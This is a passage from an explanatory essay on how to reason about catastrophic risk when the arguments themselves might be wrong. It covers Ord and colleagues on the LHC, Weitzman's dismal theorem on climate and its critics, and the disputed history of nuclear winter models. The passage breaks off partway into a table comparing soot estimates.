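A harder objection is that P(X|¬A) is a guess. *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), a blog post about an early version of Ord's argument, had already said that the right kind of estimate was unclear. Carlo Graziani, another commenter on Schneier's post, complained that the paper chained together unknowable probabilities and that, without data, its answer was as uncertain at the end as at the start. Ord and his co-authors admit that they "really have very little idea" what the value should be for the LHC.

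This objection shows that the formula shouldn't be used to calculate a risk, because changing the guess in the table above moves the answer from one in a thousand to one in a billion. But it doesn't justify the report's original figure. Anyone who uses one in a billion as the actual risk also has to show that the floor is about that low, which depends on the same unknown.

Engineers can partly remedy this by finding evidence about what happens if the main argument fails. Strigini (2025) calls the result a "backup claim". An engineer might claim an accident probability of 10<sup>−7</sup>, and add that even if this were wrong, other facts would support 10<sup>−4</sup>. Suppose the engineer is 99.9% sure of the main claim (an invented figure). Without the backup, the engineer can safely conclude only that the risk is below about one in a thousand. If the backup is certain, adding it lowers the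 upper bound to about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The backup would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but Strigini says that regulators like to see it and are right to.

Ord and his co-authors had relied on the lack of any mechanism connecting the pencil with a disaster, so Rob Adams, a third commenter on Schneier's post, invented one in which all matter would turn into pencil if someone dropped a pencil fast enough. He allowed a one-in-10,000 chance that physicists were wrong to reject "pencilets", and a one-in-10 chance that pencilets were real if they were wrong, which gave a risk of 10<sup>−5</sup>. He put the expected deaths in the millions. The correct figure for six billion people is 60,000, so he had made the kind of calculation error the paper warned about.

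The parody shows that a mechanism isn't enough, since anyone can make one up. Its weak point is the one-in-10 chance, which has no basis. Strangelets deserved more attention because physicists had derived them from an established theory of quarks, for reasons unrelated to raising alarm. So the reply to the pencil example succeeds only if there is some independent reason to take the mechanism seriously, and the formula can't be used to determine how strong that reason must be.

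Finally, the argument applies to itself. Ord and his co-authors accept this and suppose that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>,

still a hundred times the report's figure. This reply works, because a small chance that they are right is enough. Their paper also illustrates the point by accident. It gives the wrong explanation for both Kelvin's error and Castle Bravo's, but its conclusion that experts' arguments fail is still true.

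### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

Since no argument is infallible, the floor never reaches zero. Collecting more evidence of the same kind doesn't necessarily lower it. Bloomfield and Littlewood, who study the safety of computer systems, give the example of software that shuts down a reactor. If it works 4,603 times in a row in tests, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times, provided the tests resemble real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, the engineer's total doubt is about 2%. Further tests of the same kind can reduce the 1% doubt that remains after the test results, but not the 1% doubt about whether the tests resemble real use.

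A separate argument can help with that. The figures below are invented and assume that each argument has a one-in-100 chance of failing and that, if all of them fail, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10. In the last column, one in 1,000 of that failure chance comes from an assumption that all the arguments share.

| Number of arguments | Floor if they are independent | Floor if they share an assumption |
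|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 |

Each independent argument lowers the floor by a factor of 100. But with the shared assumption, the floor can't fall below one in 10,000 however many arguments people add, because they all fail if the assumption is false.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think that full independence is rarely believable. If one assumption is false, the people who made it may not understand the system very well, which makes their other assumptions more doubtful too. Engineers still use such arguments. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had two "legs" for its protection software, one based on the quality of the design process and the other on direct examination of the finished software.

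Agreement between arguments can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Kelvin's estimates for the ages of the Earth and the Sun seemed to confirm each other, which according to American Scientist undoubtedly made him more confident. Both were wrong, for different reasons. His range for the Earth was 24 million to 400 million years and his range for the Sun was anything up to 100 million, so it would have been hard for them not to agree.

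Occasionally a second argument is better than an independent one, because it tends to hold exactly when the first fails. Giddings and Mangano's first two layers are related in this way. If the quantum principles behind Hawking radiation are wrong, black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes are harmless.

However, the same two physicists wrote every layer, so a misconception they held could affect them all. Ord and his co-authors consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many such errors, as when Los Alamos asked Livermore to check its explanation of Castle Bravo.

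## Climate catastrophe and Weitzman's dismal theorem

The chance that an argument is wrong can matter more than the risk it calculates. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, came to a similar view of his own profession's arguments about climate change. Economists had been weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from the warming they thought most likely. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that much less likely disasters could outweigh everything else in the comparison. His main result, the dismal theorem, shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, however much data people collect.

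### Climate sensitivity

Weitzman's main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. It judged a value below 1.5°C very unlikely, but could not exclude values well above 4.5°C.

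The high values were hard to exclude because of feedbacks. On its own, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. But warming melts ice, which exposes darker water that absorbs more sunlight, and it puts more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, into the air. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees in this way, the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which adds up to

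sensitivity = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f).

The sensitivity is 3°C if f is 0.6, 4°C if it is 0.7, 6°C if it is 0.8 and 12°C if it is 0.9. Modest uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore becomes very large uncertainty about the worst case. The Center for Global Development's *The Dismal (Climate) Science* (2008) compares this to compound interest. With continuous compounding, $1,000 grows to about $12,000 in 50 years at 5% but to about $20,000 at 6%.

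Evidence from past climates was also inconclusive. Weitzman (2011) points out in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that carbon dioxide stayed roughly between 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years. It had passed 390 by the time he wrote and was rising faster than at any time in that record.

Weitzman estimated the danger from 22 studies that the IPCC had cited. On average, they gave a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C, and he judged that they gave about a 1% chance of one above 10°C. He then allowed for carbon escaping from thawing permafrost and the sea floor, which the usual definition of sensitivity leaves out. One study suggested that such releases would add about 0.067 to f, which would raise a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of at least 10°C of warming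 over about two centuries, and a 1% chance of at least 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built DICE, probably the best-known economic model of climate change, thought the method was wrong as well as crude. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that nobody should average the upper limits of independent studies. If one study has 10 measurements and another has 10,000, pooling the data gives almost the same limit as the larger study alone, whereas averaging the two limits gives a figure far too high. Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), saying that most climate scientists saw the studies as different models, which can't be pooled like measurements, and that even a 2% chance of such high values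 would disturb him. But Nordhaus had a good point, because separate lines of evidence against a high sensitivity should together make it less likely than any one of them does alone.

### Thin and fat tails

The theorem depends less on any of these percentages than on how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. It falls exponentially or faster in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat tail, where extreme outcomes can therefore dominate an average.

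Weitzman compared two probability curves for climate sensitivity that match for ordinary outcomes. Both give a 50% chance that it is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C. They differ in the tail, which is thin in one, as in a normal distribution (bell curve), and fat in the other, as in the Pareto distribution often used to model large fortunes.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Chance with the fat tail | Chance with the thin tail |
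|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 1 in 3 billion |

The thin-tail figure for 8°C is calculated from the formula in Weitzman's lecture *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). The table in the lecture gives 0.3%, which is ten times too high. From 6°C to 12°C, the fat-tail probability falls by a factor of about eight and the thin-tail probability by a factor of tens of millions.

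A scientist with a few dozen studies could not tell the two curves apart, because the curves differ mainly where there are no data. But if 12°C of warming would end civilisation, the risk of that happening is nearly 1% on one curve and practically zero on the other.

### Four steps to an infinite loss

The dismal theorem combines a fat tail with a particular view of how bad it is to lose almost everything.

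The first step is to put a value on consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy. Economists usually assume that each further loss hurts more than the last. Their standard formula for the welfare, or utility, from consumption C is

U(C) = C<sup>1−η</sup> ÷ (1 − η),

where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, this is simply −1/C. If today's consumption is 1, halving it takes utility from −1 to −2, and halving it again takes utility to −4. Utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero. An extra unit of consumption is worth C<sup>−η</sup>, so people living on a tenth of today's consumption would value it 100 times as much as people do now. Weitzman measures the danger by the average of this value over all possible futures. Apart from a discount for time, it is how much people today should give up to provide one more unit in the future for certain.

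Next, he writes future consumption as C = e<sup>Y</sup>. If Y is 0, nothing has changed. If Y is −1, consumption has fallen to 37% of today's level, and if Y is −5 it has fallen to 0.7%. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread, or standard deviation, s. Very bad outcomes are then so rare that the average is finite:

average of C<sup>−η</sup> = e<sup>−ημ + η²s²/2</sup>.

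But people can only estimate s from a limited number of observations, n, and a few observations can't rule out a true spread much larger than the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 99% chance that s is 1 and a 1% chance that it is 3. If s were certainly 1, the chance of Y falling at least six units below its mean would be about one in a billion. The 1% chance that s is 3 raises that to about one in 4,400. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments shows the same effect, with a wrong value of s as the flaw.

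When Weitzman averages over every possible value of s in this way, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. For a large fall in Y of size x, the height of the curve is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ x<sup>n+k</sup>, where k stands for what people knew before they had any data.

The last step is to multiply the value of an extra unit by its probability. After a fall of x, the value is e<sup>ηx</sup>, so the product is roughly

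e<sup>ηx</sup> ÷ x<sup>n+k</sup>.

With η = 2 and n + k = 10, this comes to about 0.002 at x = 5. It then rises, reaching about 23,000 at x = 20. Adding up the products for all values of x therefore gives an infinite total. More data would increase n and delay the rise, but an exponential eventually overtakes any power. Weitzman shows that the same happens with many distributions other than the normal, as long as people have to learn the spread from data.

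At x = 20, however, consumption has fallen to about two billionths of today's level, and everyone would have starved long before that. The infinity therefore comes entirely from futures in which nobody could be alive.

### A price on civilisation

Weitzman therefore set a floor under consumption, below which people die and further losses make no difference. To decide how low the floor should be, he used the "value of a statistical life", a measure from safety regulation. Economists estimate it from how much money people want for accepting a small extra risk of death. If they want 1% of a year's consumption for a risk of one in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is 100 years' consumption, which is about what studies find.

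Weitzman's parameter, λ, applies this idea to the whole of civilisation, or even to all life on Earth. With η = 2, the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + λ). If q is the probability of the catastrophe, his formulas imply that society should be willing to pay this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

share = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ).

For a 0.5% risk, Weitzman gives the answer when λ is 1,000. The other two rows follow from the same formula.

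| Value of λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The answer is always finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody knows. Weitzman thought the best anyone could hope for was to estimate λ to within about a factor of ten. The philosopher David Frank adds, in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (2017), that it isn't clear whether the value of a civilisation is the sum of the lives in it or something more.

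The formula depends only on qλ, the probability multiplied by the stakes. So once the floor is in place, the theorem reduces to an ordinary expected loss. Its practical implication is that neither the probability nor the stakes are known well enough for the result to be reliable.

Weitzman objected that the possibility of catastrophe hardly affected the results of the standard models, though he did not think that people should spend nearly everything they have on the climate. DICE put the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. Weitzman calculates that if the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, it will be 55 times as large as today without the warming and 44 times as large with it, which is equivalent to cutting the growth rate from 2% to 1.9%. With damage that mild, even a fat tail makes little difference. He added that Nordhaus had never meant the formula for such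 high temperatures. But nobody had a better one, and the world was last about that warm more than 30 million years ago.

### Nordhaus and the $10 trillion asteroid

Nordhaus thought the theorem would justify huge spending to remove even negligible risks. Suppose an asteroid might destroy humanity, and people could deflect it for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay whether the chance of destruction is one in ten billion or one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

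This is a fair objection to the infinite version of the theorem but not to the version with a floor. If λ is 1,000 and the risk is one in ten billion, the formula above gives a ten-millionth of the world's consumption, or a few million dollars. Weitzman had expected objections to the infinity, and wrote in his 2009 reply that it was easy to remove but that the answer would then depend heavily on the method used. Nordhaus had also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" about every conceivable disaster, which Weitzman called "rhetorical excess". He counted only about half a dozen serious threats comparable to climate change, including pandemics, strangelets and asteroids, and astronomers already knew the odds of an asteroid impact fairly well.

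Nordhaus's other main objection was that the theorem needs special assumptions in addition to a fat tail. In his simplified version, the loss is infinite only if people are averse enough to risk, given how fat the tail is. To estimate how fat it might be, he looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that η, the measure of risk aversion, would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally assume.

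His estimates varied widely, though, and by his rule the fattest tail he found would need an η of only about 3.3. The record is also a poor guide to a global catastrophe, because its worst collapses were all in Liberia, which could still trade with other countries and receive their aid.

Weitzman replied that Nordhaus was making a special assumption too. A gradual climate policy is justified only if the tail is thin even after allowing for every uncertainty about temperature, damage and welfare, and Weitzman asked whether anyone could claim to know that. But he had not shown that the tail must be fat. Antony Millner, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) that the fat tail comes largely from how Weitzman represents complete ignorance about the spread before any data arrive. Another standard method would give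 a thin tail, so the mathematics can't show which is right.

Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem contains no policies, so an infinite expected loss doesn't show that any action would reduce it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, they wouldn't affect how much to spend on asteroid defence. Other economists pointed out that the theorem puts an infinite value only on the first tiny amount of consumption that people can pass safely to the future. After that, the value of passing on more is finite, so there is a sensible amount to save.

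This works only if people can be certain of passing something on. Millner doubts that they can, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that some chance of catastrophe may remain whatever they do. Using the damage formula in DICE and the feedback formula above, with a normal distribution for f, he finds that the theorem can apply to actual policies if η is more than 1.5. Anything that made the worst temperatures less likely would then be extremely valuable. According to Weitzman, emissions greatly affect those chances. With his fat-tailed distribution, the probability of at least 10°C of warming is 1.9% if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 4.8% if they settle at 800. The standard analysis typically recommended letting carbon dioxide alone approach 700 parts per million.

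### Pindyck's cap

MIT economist Robert Pindyck agreed with Weitzman about the importance of catastrophe but not of fat tails. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) used a deliberately simple model in which warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)² times as much as it would be without warming. Pindyck compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution, each giving about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

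Without a cap, the average value of an extra unit is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. Pindyck thought an infinite value made no sense. Zero consumption usually means death, which is extremely bad but not infinitely so. He therefore assumed that the value stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these averages:

| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Consumption lost at that temperature | Thin tail | Fat tail |
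|---|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No cap | – | 13 | Infinite |

With the cap at 8°C, the case for action is stronger with a thin tail than with a fat one, because the thin tail gives a higher probability to warming that is bad but not extreme. So people can support strict limits on emissions without believing in fat tails or settling a dispute about probabilities that no data can resolve. Pindyck argued elsewhere that the case for strict limits has to rest on the possibility of a catastrophe, not on the standard models.

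But the table also supports Weitzman. Raising the cap from 8°C to 20°C hardly changes the thin-tail answer but nearly doubles the fat-tail one. Weitzman had already argued that if the tail is fat, any limit that makes the answer finite also largely determines its value. Pindyck's cap expresses that limit more clearly than λ does, but people still have to choose where to set it.

### Bounded losses and a different welfare function

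Some critics looked for an upper bound on climate sensitivity in climate data. Nordhaus used an ice core from Vostok, Antarctica, that records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. The two rose and fell together, partly because carbon dioxide warms the planet and partly because a warmer planet releases carbon dioxide. Attributing all the warming to carbon dioxide must therefore overestimate climate sensitivity, so the result can serve as an upper bound. He got about 11°C and suggested cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12°C.

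There may also be a limit on how quickly the Earth can warm, because the oceans take longer to reach their final temperature when climate sensitivity is higher. In a simple model that Millner describes, the time needed grows with the square of the sensitivity, so warming by any given date would be limited even if sensitivity had no upper bound.

These are good reasons to doubt the most extreme temperatures, but Weitzman argued that even if physics ruled out anything above some temperature, the damage below it could still be almost total. Millner makes the same point about the standard damage formulas, under which some consumption would survive even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If civilisation could collapse at 8°C, Nordhaus's cut-off at 12°C would not rule that out.

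Millner concludes that the fault lies in the welfare function, the formula that turns consumption into utility. Economists use the standard formula because it is convenient, but they didn't design it to evaluate the end of the world. He suggests an equally smooth alternative in which utility has a finite minimum at zero consumption. With this limit, sufficiently unlikely disasters can't change which of two policies is better. Weitzman dismissed such limits as arbitrary, but Millner replies that they seem arbitrary only to someone who already accepts the standard formula.

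This is the best mathematical answer to the theorem, but people must still decide how bad the worst outcome is. In Millner's example, the value of an extra unit of future consumption varies by a factor of 100 million as one parameter goes from 0.001 to 1. Above 1 the value hardly changes, so a reasonable choice of parameter could give a stable answer, but that choice would need to be justified.

Deciding for a whole society is harder still. Millner shows that even if each person sees a limit to how bad a catastrophe would be, the total for society may have no limit, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate it. He also finds it "manifestly absurd" to imagine consumption falling to almost nothing while the population stays the same. A welfare function for catastrophes has to include how much it matters that people die or are never born, which the formulas of Weitzman and most of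 his critics leave out.

### Learning in time, and risks on both sides

Nordhaus argued that people could watch how the climate responds and tighten their policies if it began to look dangerous. Weitzman agreed that this would be sensible if carbon dioxide left the air quickly, as smog does. But about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after 100 years, about 20% after 1,000 and about 10% after 10,000. By the time scientists had clear evidence of a disaster, it might be too late to prevent it. Weitzman admitted that nobody knew whether people would learn fast enough, but thought that relying on them to do so was closer to faith than to science.

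As an emergency measure, aircraft could spray sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which might cool the Earth quickly. The Center for Global Development warned that this could also change clouds and rainfall in ways nobody can predict. Weitzman favoured research into spraying but accepted that it "has its own fat-tailed problems". In his original paper, he said he didn't know how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of nuclear power, sulphur spraying and storing carbon under the sea.

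The theorem can't help with this comparison. If both choices have an infinite expected loss, the difference between them is undefined. With a floor, both losses are finite, but if both choices could end civilisation, λ is the same on each side and cancels out. The decision then depends on which catastrophe is more probable, and not knowing those probabilities was the original problem.

Weitzman's comparison with insurance is weaker when a precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. He imagined a homeowner who hears from one expert that fire insurance is essential and from another, equally credible, that it is unnecessary. The homeowner should lean towards buying it, because being wrong without insurance is so much worse. But buying insurance can't cause a fire. The argument therefore works well for replacing coal with wind power, which has no obvious way of ending civilisation, but badly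 for sulphur spraying.

### The narrower range and government policy

Climate scientists have since learned more about how high climate sensitivity could be. In 2021 the IPCC kept its best estimate of 3°C but narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Its very likely range, which has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, was 2°C to 5°C. It reached these figures by combining evidence from the physics of feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. The Center for Global Development was too pessimistic when it predicted in 2008 that research would do little to reduce the estimated chance of a sensitivity between 5°C and 8°C.

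Researchers still disagree, with estimates both inside and outside that range. In 2025 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues argued for 4.5°C, give or take half a degree. The same year, five critics of mainstream climate science wrote a report for the US Department of Energy that highlighted estimates of roughly 1.8°C to 2.7°C. Hansen's figure would make the most likely outcome much worse, but neither set of estimates supports Weitzman's 5% chance of more than 7°C.

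The new evidence has made the tail smaller but has not shown whether it is thin. If there is now a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C, and the probability falls as slowly as on Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, the chance of at least 10°C is about 0.6%, less than half his figure. On a normal curve with the same 5% chance and a middle value of 3°C, the chance of at least 10°C is a few in a billion. The theorem's other main input, the damage at very high temperatures, is still mostly guesswork.

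No government appears to have based its climate policy on the theorem. The closest test came in 2010, when a US government working group estimated the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, for use in regulations. The group used a fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity but cut off the tail at 10°C, the kind of limit Weitzman had complained about. According to Frank, one of the group's three models, PAGE, gave a cost of about $43 a ton if greenhouse gases settled at 550 parts per million.

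The economist Simon Dietz ran the same model with a fat tail, allowing losses of up to 99% of consumption. For the same level of greenhouse gases, he got averages between $224 and $378. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dietz also gave more weight to the distant future. His results still varied considerably with that weight. Weitzman had suggested that catastrophe might matter more than how people discount the future, but both mattered in this model.

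Governments instead agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C. Like Compton's limit of three in a million, this limit was fixed in advance, but it applies to temperature, not the probability of a catastrophe.

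## Nuclear winter: four decades of disputed models

Scientists who study nuclear winter fear that soot from cities burning in a large nuclear war would rise so high, and stay up so long, that the Earth would grow dark and cold and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. There has never been such a war, so they can't check their models against its effects on the climate, as climate scientists can with warming that has already happened.

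Researchers have argued about nuclear winter since 1983. Most agree on roughly what a given amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would do to the climate. They mainly dispute how much soot a nuclear war would put there.

### From explosions to famine

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings and breaking gas lines. But the blast can also blow out flames, or bury fuel under rubble where it burns slowly.

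The intensity of the fires depends largely on the fuel load, the amount of burnable material in an area. With enough fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which one column of hot air rises over the whole burning area and draws in wind from every side. A firestorm burns nearly all the fuel inside it and lifts smoke much higher than a moving line of fire does.

The most important part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, because it absorbs a lot of sunlight. As the plume rises and cools, water condenses on some of the smoke particles and carries them down as rain, a process called rainout. Soot that stays in the troposphere, the lowest 7 to 20 kilometres of the atmosphere, usually lasts only a week or so. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the world. Sunlight also heats the soot, which warms the air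 around it and makes it rise, so smoke that stopped just below the stratosphere can end up well inside it.

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

area burned × fuel load × share of fuel that burns × share of burned fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that gets that high.

Researchers measure soot from nuclear fires in teragrams (Tg), each a million tonnes. Suppose 100 bombs each burn an area where 250,000 people live, with 11 tonnes of burnable material per person. If all of it burns and 2% becomes soot, the fires produce 5.5 Tg of soot. If 90% of that soot rises into the stratosphere, about 5 Tg reaches it.

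If each of the five factors could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. Independent errors would usually partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about a factor of five. But these errors may not be independent, since a city with more fuel is more likely to have a firestorm and to send its soot higher.

The share of direct sunlight that gets through the soot is e<sup>−τ</sup>, where τ is the soot's optical depth, a measure of how opaque it is. That share is 61% at an optical depth of 0.5, 14% at 2 and 0.7% at 5. The land cools quickly and rainfall drops within about two weeks, so crops have to survive cold and drought as well as dim light.

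The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, follows the same chain. The committee concluded that the overall uncertainty always increases along it. There is at least one exception, when an effect is near its maximum. If soot already blocks 99% of the sunlight, it hardly matters whether the true amount is twice as large, and once a harvest has failed completely, colder weather can't make it worse. Uncertainty about the soot therefore matters most for smaller wars, after which crops might or might not survive.

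### TTAPS and its publicity

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could cut the midday summer sun over half the northern hemisphere by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not work out how cold it would get. A group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan already had a suitable model, developed to study atmospheric dust. Sagan wrote in *Nuclear Winter* (1983), an article for the newspaper supplement *Parade*, that the group had tested its methods on volcanic eruptions. The cooling it calculated, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements.

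Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published their results in *Science* as *Nuclear winter* (1983). The study became known by their initials, TTAPS. Its main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, with about 10,400 explosions and a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities or industry. The fires would produce about 225 Tg of smoke, and temperatures in the interior of the northern continents would fall to about −23°C.

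A much smaller war of 100 megatons, aimed entirely at the centres of 100 cities, also brought months of freezing weather. This was the most surprising result, and it suggested that the climate might suddenly deteriorate beyond some threshold. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, put the threshold very roughly at a few hundred explosions over cities. But the small war looked so destructive partly because the group assumed that 3.3% of the material burned in city centres rose as smoke, rather than the 1.1% it assumed in the main scenario.

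TTAPS also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to carry heat in from the oceans. Sagan thought that a three-dimensional model might reduce the cooling by about 30%, but he left out this correction to provide "a small margin of safety". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also made pessimistic assumptions when they asked whether a bomb could ignite the air, but these strengthened their argument because they were trying to show that it couldn't. Such assumptions weaken a warning, because nobody can tell how much of the predicted harm comes from them. But Sagan also left out effects that could have made the winter longer, such as upper air too dry for rain to remove the soot.

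Sagan acknowledged that "apocalyptic predictions" need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about smaller matters. Almost 100 scientists had gone over the findings at a meeting in April 1983, and he thanked Bethe and Teller for discussing or reviewing his article on policy. But his group announced its results at a Washington conference on 31 October, nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes the accompanying publicity campaign.

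It was reasonable to warn the public early, because the United States and the Soviet Union had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons and no experiment could settle the question. But treating a rough threshold as a guide to how many weapons the world could safely keep was less reasonable. Sagan wrote of an "apparently inescapable conclusion" that countries must cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, although the *Science* paper described its results as "necessarily imprecise".

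### Nuclear autumn

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model with winds and seasons. In their simulations, air from the oceans warmed the land, and rain removed much of the smoke. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they reported that northern land would cool by roughly 10°C to 15°C in summer, and by much less in winter. July would feel more like autumn, so people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought that human extinction was now extremely unlikely.

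Many people took this as a refutation, and it did refute the most extreme claims, but for farmers the difference is smaller than the names suggest. Sagan had cited an estimate that cooling of 12°C to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and maize even if farms were otherwise working normally. Thompson and Schneider also continued to warn of famine in countries far from the fighting.

Scientists at the time knew little about the smoke. In 1985 the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, considered wars that would produce anywhere from 20 to 650 Tg of smoke. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the studies published up to 2020. They found that models from the early 1990s, which included oceans and were run for longer, still predicted that average land temperature would fall by 10°C to 20°C. The predicted cold was less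 severe than in 1983, but no one had shown that a large war would leave the climate unharmed.

### Smoke over Kuwait and Australia

In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Other scientists expected the smoke to stay low. The retreating Iraqi army started more than 600 fires the following month.

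*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports measurements made from two aircraft in May and June 1991. Near the fires, the smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight. But the flights found none above about 6 kilometres, and the stratosphere there began at about 13. The fires produced only about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case predictions had assumed, and the particles attracted water, so rain could remove them within days. The smoke did not harm Asia's harvests, and Sagan later admitted he had been wrong.

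The Kuwait oil fires were a good test of Sagan's forecast but a limited test of nuclear winter theory, although some people treat them as a test the theory failed. They produced 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, so they would have needed about four years to produce 5 Tg. They were also much too weak to form a firestorm. Each well gave off roughly 300 megawatts and stood about a kilometre from the next, so the fires averaged about 300 watts per square metre, less than bright sunshine. By a rough calculation, a city centre with the fuel load in TTAPS would give off about 70,000 watts per square metre if it burned for six hours.

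The measurements did show that one number in the models was probably too high. Nuclear winter researchers had assumed that about 6% of burning oil would become soot. Hobbs and Radke measured less than 1% for the wells, and 1.6% and 2.8% for two burning pools of oil, which are a better guide to what would happen in a war. Oil and similar fuels produced about a third of all soot in the models, so using the figures for the pools would reduce the total by roughly a fifth. The correction is worth making but would not rule out a nuclear winter.

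The Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 were a better test of lofting. Satellites tracked their smoke as the sun heated it and it rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months. The National Academies committee estimated that about a quarter of the smoke particles reached the stratosphere, with an error almost as large as the estimate. Its central figures, 1.1 Tg in the stratosphere out of 7.5 Tg in total, give only 15%. Either way, the fires showed that smoke can lift itself if it starts high enough; the smoke in Kuwait had started too low.

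The Australian smoke was only about 2% soot, though, and most of the rest was organic material. Some nuclear war simulations assume pure soot, which absorbs more sunlight, rises faster and stays up longer. Nobody knows what the mixture would be over a burning city.

### A regional war and the missing soot

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues studied a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They assumed that each would burn 13 square kilometres of a crowded city, as happened at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel from the number of people living there. This gave about 5 Tg of soot. In their climate model, the average surface temperature fell by 1.25°C and rainfall by about 10%, and the cooling lasted roughly a decade.

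The drop in temperature is small next to those predicted in 1983, but Sagan had pointed out that the eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C and was followed by Europe's "year without a summer". Robock and his colleagues also re-examined the effects of a war between the superpowers. With 150 Tg of soot, they found cooling of 7°C to 8°C that lasted for years, and a 45% drop in rainfall. They repeated the study with a different climate model in 2019 and got similar results.

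In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached a very different conclusion about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They modeled the same number of bombs, but simulated the fire itself instead of assuming how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

| | Toon, Robock and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
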